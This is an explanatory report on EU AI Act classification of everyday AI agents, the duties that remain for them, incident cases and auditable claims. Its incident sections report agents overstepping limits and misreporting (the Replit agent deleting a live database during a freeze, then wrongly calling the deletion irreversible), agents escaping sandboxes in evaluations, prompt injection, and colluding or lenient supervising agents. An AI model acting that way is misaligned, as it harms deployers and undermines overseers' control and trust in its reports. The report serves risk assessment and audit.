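# Assurance and Audit Evidence for AI Systems Not Classed as High-Risk

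## The legal boundary and the duties that remain

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, write code and handle documents. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation covering AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Most everyday business agents fall outside that class, but they can still lose a company money, leak personal data or commit the company to a promise it didn't intend to make. The Act prescribes much of the evidence a company must keep for high-risk systems, but the company and those who rely on it (its insurers, business partners and board) have to decide for themselves what evidence they need for other systems.

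In an invented example, a retailer runs a refund agent that handles 20,000 requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and pays. It can pay up to €200 without human approval, but a member of staff must approve anything higher. This limit is a control, meaning a measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure. The retailer tells its insurer that the agent never pays more than €200 without approval. That statement is a claim, and the payment records are evidence, meaning material that bears on whether the claim is true. An accountant who compares the records with criteria fixed beforehand and reports a conclusion has carried out an audit. This gives the insurer assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence. The assurance covers only that claim, so the insurer has learned nothing about whether the agent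 refunds the right customers.

The Act assigns duties by role. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If the invented retailer bought its refund agent from a software company, that company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer built the agent itself on a licensed language model, the retailer is both provider and deployer.

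### The classification test

The test does not depend on whether a system is an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define "agent", but that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) agree in *Regulating AI Agents* and add that being an AI system does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

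Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page has the text as it stood before this year's amendment.

One route to high-risk status runs through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws covering things like toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product also needs a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. This route matters little for office software, and it matters less now that lawmakers have narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

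The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It lists specific uses under each area, and only those uses count.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but they are the best available indication of how national authorities will apply it.

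A system on the Annex III list can still escape under Article 6(3), if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission gives the example of software that sorts school applications by grade level without judging the applicants. Software that scores or ranks them does more than that and loses the exemption.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished document. If it produces a substantially different answer, it is no longer improving the old one.
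- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Checking a teacher's grading for anomalies is the standard example.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation about the individual case goes too far.

The provider makes this assessment itself, but the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. On its reading, a provider cannot exempt a system by requiring a human to sign off on its output, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. A provider also cannot exempt a ranking tool by splitting it into small modules that are each harmless alone, because linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. The Commission names agentic systems as a case where this applies.

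A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four exemptions. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how well people will do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

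The profiling rule only removes an exemption, so it does not affect a system that was never on the Annex III list. The invented refund agent could score customers on how likely they are to be abusing the returns policy and remain outside the high-risk class, although data protection law would then apply to the scoring.

Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. These duties apply only to systems on the high-risk list. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format for recruiters may therefore need a written assessment and a database entry, while an agent that moves money all day needs neither because it isn't on the list.

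### Three cases

The invented refund agent is the easy case to classify. It is not a safety component, and refunding a pair of shoes is not a use listed in Annex III. The nearest area is essential services, which covers deciding eligibility for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and handling emergency calls. Nannini and colleagues include a nearly identical agent in a table of common types, a customer service agent that retrieves order history and processes refunds. They list transparency and data protection duties for it and warn that it becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. So if the retailer also let the agent judge which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would probably become high-risk, even if the software had hardly changed.

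An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Annex III lists recruitment and selection among the employment uses, and none of the exemptions applies. Ranking is more than a procedural task, judging each candidate is more than preparation, and evaluating someone's suitability for a job is profiling, which rules out an exemption in any case. The agent is still high-risk if a manager makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, tells employers that a tool can be high-risk because it materially influences a human's decision.

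The size of the possible loss does not affect how either agent is classified. The invented refund agent would pay out €4 million in a month if it paid every request at its limit, but this does not make it high-risk. The ranking agent is high-risk even in a firm that hires two people a year. The Act's high-risk class concerns harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so when the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes most AI systems as posing "limited to no risk", it is not referring to a retailer's risk of losing money.

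The harder case is a general office agent that drafts emails, searches files and summarises documents. A manager gives it eighty job applicants' CVs and asks it to rank them. Has the system become high-risk, and if so, who owes the duties?

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act ties to the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding candidate screening in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the product doing it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, a presumption that widely marketed multi-purpose systems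 are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar. On that reading, our office agent may have been high-risk before the manager opened it. If so, its provider owes the duties of a high-risk system's provider, and the employer is the deployer of a high-risk system.

If the provider instead excluded recruitment clearly and in all its materials, Article 25 applies. A deployer that modifies the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, and the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. Since this year's amendment, the original provider must normally help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing.

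The duty to help does not apply where the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The same clear exclusion that keeps the provider out of the high-risk class also frees it from having to hand anything over. The employer then has a provider's obligations but no right to the documents it would need to meet them. The duty to help seems to matter mainly for products with a narrow purpose whose maker never mentioned high-risk use, such as a tool sold only for summarising meetings.

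It is less clear how much it takes to "modify the intended purpose". One manager entering a single prompt is very different from a personnel department making the agent part of its hiring process. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled how far authorities may look beyond a provider's stated purpose to actual use, though they think the draft guidelines help. A cautious employer would treat the manager's ranking as high-risk use and either stop it or plan for the duties. It can do either only if it knows about the ranking, so a record of what staff use an agent for is useful even when the agent is nominally harmless.

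Colorado's 2024 AI statute drew a similar boundary. It defined a system as high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in fields such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Retail refunds are not on that list either. The definition depended more on what a system does in deployment than on what its provider intended, so the office agent would have been easier to classify. The legislature postponed the statute in 2025 before it took effect, so the 2024 wording illustrates the approach but does not establish anyone's present duties.

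### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It mainly delayed the high-risk duties. Those for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 6 and the duty to document an exemption also apply from these later dates.

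Lawmakers gave delays in technical standards and national authorities as their reasons. The standards matter because the Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with its requirements if it meets the corresponding official European standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, in its October 2026 update, lists one such standard for AI providers, on quality management. The others are still in development.

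Until December 2027, an employer buying an applicant-ranking agent is in a similar position to the invented retailer. The vendor does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for risk management, technical documentation or conformity assessment. The employer can ask for evidence, but the vendor can decline. Other laws still apply to hiring, especially data protection law, but assurance about how the agent itself behaves is largely voluntary for both high-risk systems and others.

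Some systems will stay outside the new duties for longer. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Lawmakers specified that this rule applies by type and model, so once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same design share the grace period. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors of agents often replace the underlying language model, and the value of the grace period could depend on whether such a replacement is a significant change of design. A buyer in 2028 cannot assume that a ranking agent on sale has been through the full procedure.

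Two smaller changes concern duties that people sometimes believe the amendment abolished. The Commission had proposed ending the registration requirement for providers relying on an Article 6(3) exemption, but Parliament and Council rejected that, according to the law firm Cooley. These providers must still register their systems, with two fewer items on the form, and must still produce a written assessment.

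The other change is to AI literacy, which in the Act means the skills and understanding that people need to use AI systems sensibly. Until July, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Now they must "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The first paragraph of the new Article 4 still binds providers and deployers directly, so Cooley goes a little further than the text when it summarises the change as a shift of the duty towards the Commission and member states. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, says that compliance in practice means documenting training and awareness programmes without certifying anyone's competence. The duty covers all AI systems, so the invented retailer must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who supervise its refund agent, and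 a training record would be sensible evidence that it did.

### Duties outside the high-risk class

Smith, in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a practitioner's summary by one of the paper's co-authors, counts the AI Act as one of at least nine EU instruments that someone building or deploying agents has to plan for. Which instruments apply depends mostly on what data the agent reads, whom it writes to and what it can change. Smith advises making an inventory of these before classifying the agent, which seems right, and the inventory is also a good starting point for an auditor.

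The AI Act still partly applies to the invented refund agent. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required that people be informed when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, a grace period that has just ended. These duties are comparatively easy to check, for example by looking at whether customers see the notice.

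Data protection law is more demanding. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an agent processes personal data, and a refund agent will almost always process names, addresses and order histories. Smith reports that the Spanish data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026 and adopted a "rule of 2". Under this rule, an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action affecting individuals, all at once.

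The invented refund agent comes close to breaking that rule. Its input is whatever a customer types. It makes decisions that affect individuals, and it reads their purchases and perhaps their payment details, though it is debatable whether those count as sensitive. The approval step provides human oversight only for payments above €200. As described, nobody reviews refusals, which are the decisions customers are most likely to complain about.

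The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Nannini and colleagues list that provision for recruitment agents but not for customer service agents. The omission is probably fair for most refunds. Refusing money that a customer is legally owed looks closer to the provision's threshold, and the retailer would do well to let the customer reach a person. The GDPR's text may also change. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) notes that a separate omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, was still awaiting approval in July.

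Two further laws apply mainly to software suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including standalone software that connects to a network. According to Smith, its duty to report vulnerabilities applies from September 2026, and full conformity is due in late 2027. If the retailer bought its agent as such a product, the vendor holds these duties, and the retailer can reasonably ask how the vendor meets them.

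The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of fault. People can claim compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, so a customer whose refund never arrived could not use the directive to recover the money. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026, and a company needs to check whether its own country has done so.

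Which sector rules apply depends on who runs the agent. DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and extends to their technology suppliers. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, applies where agents serve organisations it classes as essential or important. DORA will usually not cover an ordinary retailer, but a bank that ran the same refund agent for card disputes would have to treat it as part of its wider technology risk, even though the agent's AI Act class would not change.

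The remaining duties come from consumer and contract law, which probably matters most to the invented retailer from day to day. People who buy goods online in the EU can generally withdraw from the purchase within 14 days and get their money back, and they have remedies when goods are faulty. If the agent turns away a customer who is entitled to a refund or other remedy, the retailer is in breach, whatever caused the refusal. Courts have also begun to hold companies to what their chatbots tell customers. Business partners can add further duties by contract. None of this protects the retailer from an agent that is too generous. Refunding €180 to someone who was owed nothing breaks no consumer law, and the retailer bears the loss.

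## What goes wrong: incidents, rulings and claims

Overpaying a refund is one of several ways an everyday agent can cost its deployer money. The operational risks fall into six kinds: wrong output that someone relies on, unauthorised or destructive action, security compromise, data leakage, supplier change or outage, and failures among interacting agents. These kinds describe what happens, and one incident can belong to several.

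*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts failures by where they arise. A failure may start in a technical component, in the loop in which an agent plans, acts and checks its work, in conduct that exceeds the agent's authority, or in the network of agents and its governance. This suits an engineer looking for a cause, but insurers and boards usually start from the loss, so sorting by event is more useful to them.

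### Wrong output that someone relies on

A language model can hallucinate, producing a fluent answer that has no basis in fact. An agent can also go wrong when its source is genuine. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed in isolation. In both cases, the loss occurs when someone acts on the answer.

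The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page which said that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the reduced fare within days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused to pay.

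The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what a chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Having the correct information on another page did not excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another.

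Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 and not the C$1,630.36 it uses, so the award seems to be C$10 short.)

The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but it shows how missing evidence can weaken a company's defence. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, and it offered no figure of its own for the bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's. It also supplied no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show how it checked the chatbot's answers would at least have had a basis for arguing that it took reasonable care.

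The same omission means nobody can tell from the decision why the chatbot was wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, counts the case as a hallucination. That may be right, but the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, and an outdated scripted answer would have led to the same ruling.

AI errors can also affect professional work. Pan and colleagues note that a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the Australian government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of the fee of about A$440,000. Deloitte therefore bore some of the loss, and the government bore the rest because it had paid for a report it could not fully trust. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell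 said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in one of its court filings, a case that Trout and colleagues also cite.

### Unauthorised or destructive action

An agent with access to software tools can do damage even if nobody believes what it writes. Usually its credentials allow more than its task requires, and the only safeguard is an instruction in its prompt.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be reversed, and Lemkin restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and announced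 that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin lost working time, and Replit bore the cost of the refund and the redesign.

The freeze failed because it was only a written instruction. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent instructions as detailed as those for an inexperienced employee, but no more access than an untrusted software account. They want permissions and independent checks to enforce these limits, so that the agent cannot waive them. For example, the invented refund agent cannot exceed its €200 limit, even when confused, if the payment system enforces it. If the limit is only a line in the agent's instructions, the agent can break it, as Lemkin's agent broke the freeze.

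More capable agents can also get past technical barriers. Pan and colleagues cite several cybersecurity evaluations from 2026 in which agents broke out of their containment, or used a network connection left open, and affected real systems. The evaluators had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards, so these cases are weak evidence of how a refund agent would behave in normal use. They do show that an environment called a sandbox may not be isolated from real systems.

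### Security compromise

An attacker can turn an agent, or any AI tool with access to company systems, against its owner. One way is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Another is to steal an employee's access and use the tool as the employee would.

The largest case on record involving a company's own AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for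 a new job, and after several rounds of sham interviews sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers and emptied five internet-connected wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

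Binance was slow to stop the thieves because it had to work out how to revoke access during the theft, according to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of several techniques. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the tool was new. The poisoned software, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and over-broad permission were all classic methods, he said, and none required a model.

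The engineer whose computer opened the way to the theft was tricked by a fake job interview. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026), an article in the magazine Futurism, instead attributes the theft to vibe coding, which means writing software by prompting an AI model. This is probably because the first engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, as Greig reports, but an engineer can download a tampered copy of any program.

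Segal seems closer to the truth. None of these accounts explains what the internal tool did on 20 October. It may have run commands with excessive permissions or only helped the attackers find their way around, so nobody outside Binance can judge whether the theft would have failed without the tool. The case is good evidence that attackers will use an internal AI tool if they find one, but weak evidence that the tool caused a $6.3 billion loss.

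Binance bore most of the cost. It had pledged to cover all customer losses, and on 3 December Brooks (2026) reported in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that it had reimbursed users, leaving about $500 million in its emergency fund. By early November, Binance and other platforms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, leaving some $3.5 billion still missing. Sellers (2026) noted in *Binance's $6.3bn hack began with a fake job offer* that the exchange had no cyber insurance.

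### Data leakage

Companies often connect agents to several data stores that used to be separate. An agent may then show one customer another customer's order, or send confidential text to an outside service. Its conversation logs are also a risk, because employees type things into a chat window that they would never put in a shared folder.

Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal AI platform called Lilli to search the firm's knowledge and analyse documents. In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall reported that its autonomous agent had broken into Lilli within two hours. The flaw allowed SQL injection, a long-known attack that hides database commands in an ordinary request. CodeWall said that the flaw exposed 46.5 million chat messages and that its agent could have changed Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that govern how the assistant behaves. A malicious intruder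 could have used that access to quietly alter the advice consultants received.

McKinsey said it fixed the problem quickly and that an outside forensic firm found no evidence that unauthorised parties had accessed client data. CodeWall sells security testing, so it had a reason to publicise the intrusion, and McKinsey had a reason to play it down. Both accounts could be partly true, because a database can be open without anyone having copied the client files. McKinsey paid for the repair and the investigation, and no client has publicly reported a loss. Evaluating the language model alone would not have revealed the flaw, which was in the web software around the model.

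### Supplier change or outage

Most companies build agents on a model that another company hosts. The supplier can replace the model, retire it, misconfigure it or suffer an outage, so the agent may change even when the deployer changes nothing. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about one configuration may stop being valid when the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, and that the deployer should retest whatever the change affects.

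If the invented refund agent stopped for a day, about 670 requests would pile up for staff to handle, so the outage would be easy to notice. A decline in quality is harder to notice and can go on for weeks. In September 2025, Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, published a postmortem about three infrastructure bugs that had intermittently degraded Claude's answers since August. One bug sent requests to wrongly configured servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not captured the problem users were reporting.

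Companies that had built products on Claude were the first to bear the cost of the bad answers, and supplier contracts rarely shift that cost to the supplier. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that vendors' standard terms typically cap liability at twelve months of fees and offer no performance warranty. One supplier's failure can also affect many deployers at once. Companies build agents on general-purpose models called foundation models, and according to Trout and colleagues, three providers of these models account for over 80% of deployments.

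### Failures among interacting agents

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others or check their work. Trout and colleagues adopt a classification that divides the resulting failures into miscoordination, where agents fail to align their actions; conflict, where they pursue incompatible goals; and collusion, where they cooperate against the interests of users or society.

Pan and colleagues describe two problems from recent experiments. In some hierarchies, agents breach authorisation more often as the chain of delegation lengthens, even while they complete more of their tasks. Agents built on the same model also tend to fail on the same cases, so nobody can calculate the whole system's reliability by treating their errors as independent.

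Suppose the invented retailer adds a second agent to check the first. The refund agent makes a wrong payment on 1% of requests, and the checker misses 5% of ordinary errors in testing. If the two agents failed independently, wrong payments would fall to 0.05% of requests, or ten a month. If the checker uses the same model and misses half of the refund agent's actual errors, wrong payments fall only to 0.5%, or a hundred a month.

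Commercial losses of this kind are poorly documented, and the nearest well-described case is an experiment. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its offices and later added a second agent as chief executive, partly to impose financial discipline. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The loss was small and fell on the experimenters, but the supervising agent was lenient in the same way as the agent it supervised. A company that counts an AI reviewer as a control should therefore test the reviewer together with the system it reviews.

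### Counting lawsuits

The most widely quoted figure on AI claims is a 978% increase in lawsuits from 2021 to 2025. It comes from *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* by Hill and Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, who worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the insurance start-up Testudo. Risk & Insurance reports that there were more than 700 US suits between 2020 and 2025, and that annual growth rose from 59% in 2024 to 137% in 2025.

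If the percentage refers to suits filed per year, the growth rates and the total imply roughly 30 to 35 suits in 2021 and 330 to 375 in 2025, so the percentage is large partly because the starting number was small.

It is also unclear what the figure counts. Risk & Insurance describes the suits as related to generative AI, while Insurance Journal calls them AI-related, which is much broader. *Gallagher Re* (2026), an article on the trade site Captive.com, dates the same increase from 2020. None of the three gives the rule for including a case. Ross (2026) reported for S&P Global that Testudo has technology that scans US litigation data, and the count probably draws on it. Testudo also sells insurance against generative AI liability, so it gains when companies worry about lawsuits. That doesn't make the count wrong, but it gives a buyer reason to ask for the method.

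Other counts are much lower. The consulting firm J.S. Held (2026) had 426 AI cases in its worldwide tracker at the end of June 2026. It recorded 73 new suits in the first half of the year, which it put at 86% of the total for 2025. That implies about 85 suits in 2025, a quarter of the number implied by Gallagher Re's figures. Trout and colleagues took 415 entries from a George Washington University database, removed four duplicates, and searched the rest for terms such as "chatbot" and the names of well-known models. That left 217 cases, of which 173 dated from 2023 to 2025. Gallagher Re's figures imply roughly 550 to 630 for the same three years. All three sources show growth, but their counts differ so widely that any total needs to be quoted with its definition.

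None of them measures the losses of ordinary deployers well. Of Gallagher Re's cases, 11.9% involved patent infringement, 11.2% copyright infringement, and 10.2% personal injury, which here includes misuse of personal data. Many such suits concern how a developer built or trained a model. A suit is only an allegation, and the number filed depends on what lawyers think they can win. Moffatt's claim would be missing from a count of US suits because it was Canadian, and a €180 refund paid to the wrong person would never reach a court.

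### Incidents compared with usage

More people use AI every year, so incidents would probably rise even if the systems were improving. Trout and colleagues tried to adjust for growth in use with a measure similar to deaths per mile driven in road safety. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and many co-authors work for insurers or AI developers, but in the appendix they are unusually frank about the weaknesses of their method.

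They built one index of incidents and one of usage, covering 2023 to 2025, and set each data series to 1 at its 2023 level before averaging. The incident index has four series:

- public reports in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection that relies heavily on media coverage
- OpenAI's disclosures of content notices, moderation actions and reports to a US child-protection body
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and similar reports
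- the lawsuits from the George Washington University database

The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on model access, which counts double.

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 robustness checks that each left out one or two series. It rose sharply in the remaining check, which left out both the public incident reports and the lawsuits and so relied only on company disclosures, which have large gaps for 2023.

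So the fall depends on at least one of two sources that capture only what becomes public. The authors suspect that the incident database increasingly misses cases, because failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. If so, the ratio would fall even if the systems had not improved. The measure of usage can also lower the ratio, because newer models process far more text while reasoning about a task. A single refund might take ten times as much computation as before. Some biases raise the ratio instead. For example, the company disclosures include harms that the company prevented, which inflates the incident count.

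The only comparison within a single company is much less striking. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Even this comparison may partly reflect better detection, and it mostly concerns what consumers type into a chatbot. None of the series records how often a business agent takes a wrong action. The index is decent evidence that public incidents have grown more slowly than AI use, but an insurer can learn very little from it about the error rate of a refund agent.

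It also leaves out the size of losses. Trout and colleagues themselves think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast the 2022 refund dispute with wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. Total losses can rise even while the rate of incidents falls.

### The missing denominator

Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator, such as the number of agents in use, the tasks they attempted or the payments they made. Case reports rarely include one. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They want incident registries to publish the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls alongside the reports.

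In this example, which uses invented figures, refund agents like the retailer's spread from 10 companies to 100, each handling 20,000 requests a month.

| Invented figures, per month | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Wrong payments | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong payments per 10,000 requests | 5 | 2.5 |
| Share of wrong payments that become public | 1 in 10 | 1 in 25 |
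| Public cases | 10 | 20 |
| Public cases per 10,000 requests | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Wrong payments rise fivefold while the error rate halves, so a newspaper reporting a surge and a vendor reporting an improvement could both be right. An insurer covering all the companies would still pay for five times as many errors. Someone who saw only the public cases would think the error rate had fallen by 80%. If only 1 in 75 wrong payments became public in the second year, the same 20 public cases would represent 1,500 wrong payments, and the true error rate would have risen by 50%.

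Case reports are still good evidence for some purposes. A single case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, and a detailed one shows the order of events and where a control could have interrupted them. The Binance accounts show that replacing an infected computer did not undo what the attackers had learned from it. Cases also show what failures cost, but only for failures that someone had a reason to make public. Moffatt went to a tribunal, and CodeWall had a product to sell. A company that absorbs its own losses usually has no reason to publicise them.

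Under-reporting also happens inside companies. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that an employee who suspects a fake job interview can report it only by admitting to looking for another job. The invented retailer has a similar problem. Customers will complain when its agent wrongly refuses them, but most won't report being overpaid. An incident record built from complaints would therefore make the agent look too strict, even if its main error was overpaying.

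The retailer knows that it handles 20,000 requests a month, a total that the public databases lack. If it checks a random sample of 500 decisions and finds five wrong payments, it can estimate an error rate of about 1%, or about 200 wrong payments a month, including any that nobody complained about.

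## When a claim about an agent can be checked

The retailer's estimate of 200 wrong payments a month depends on what it counts as wrong. Two reviewers who disagree about late returns will get different totals from the same 500 decisions, and an insurer who sees only the total cannot tell which rule produced it. A statement like "our agent is safe" is even more ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent never overpays, that it never leaks an address, or that no customer can talk it into doing either. It also doesn't specify a period or what finding would make it false, so an auditor could read every log the retailer owns and still have no basis for a conclusion.

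Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when someone has specified four things before reaching any verdict:

- the policy, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, meaning which findings lead to which verdict

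A claim that all of an agent's actions of a given kind complied with a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is contradicted if the records establish that even one of those actions broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. When the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the period, because an incomplete record may have lost an approval that was given.

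The idea of an undecidable verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier framework by several of the same researchers. *Auditable Agents* points out that leaving one field out of a log can make a whole class of policies impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, a payment log without amounts cannot settle any claim about a €200 limit, even if it lists every payment.

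### What the method borrows from accountants

Accountants take similar steps before accepting an assurance job. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on anything other than historical financial statements. Under this standard, an accountant must first establish that the criteria are suitable, that the report's readers will have access to them, and that the necessary evidence can probably be obtained. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Vague descriptions of expectations, such as "safe", do not qualify.

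The standard uses customer satisfaction as an example. One company might measure it by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another by repeat purchases within three months. Both are possible criteria, but they give different results, so a reader has to know which one the company used. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence.

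The standard also has an equivalent of the undecidable verdict. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. If the client's restrictions are likely to prevent a conclusion, the accountant must normally refuse the job. A company that gives an auditor only the agent's own log should therefore expect the auditor to turn down some claims.

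### The email case

Zhao and colleagues work through one claim in detail, using records constructed for teaching. They have not tested the method on a running agent. In the example, a firm has an agent that reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them out. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email".

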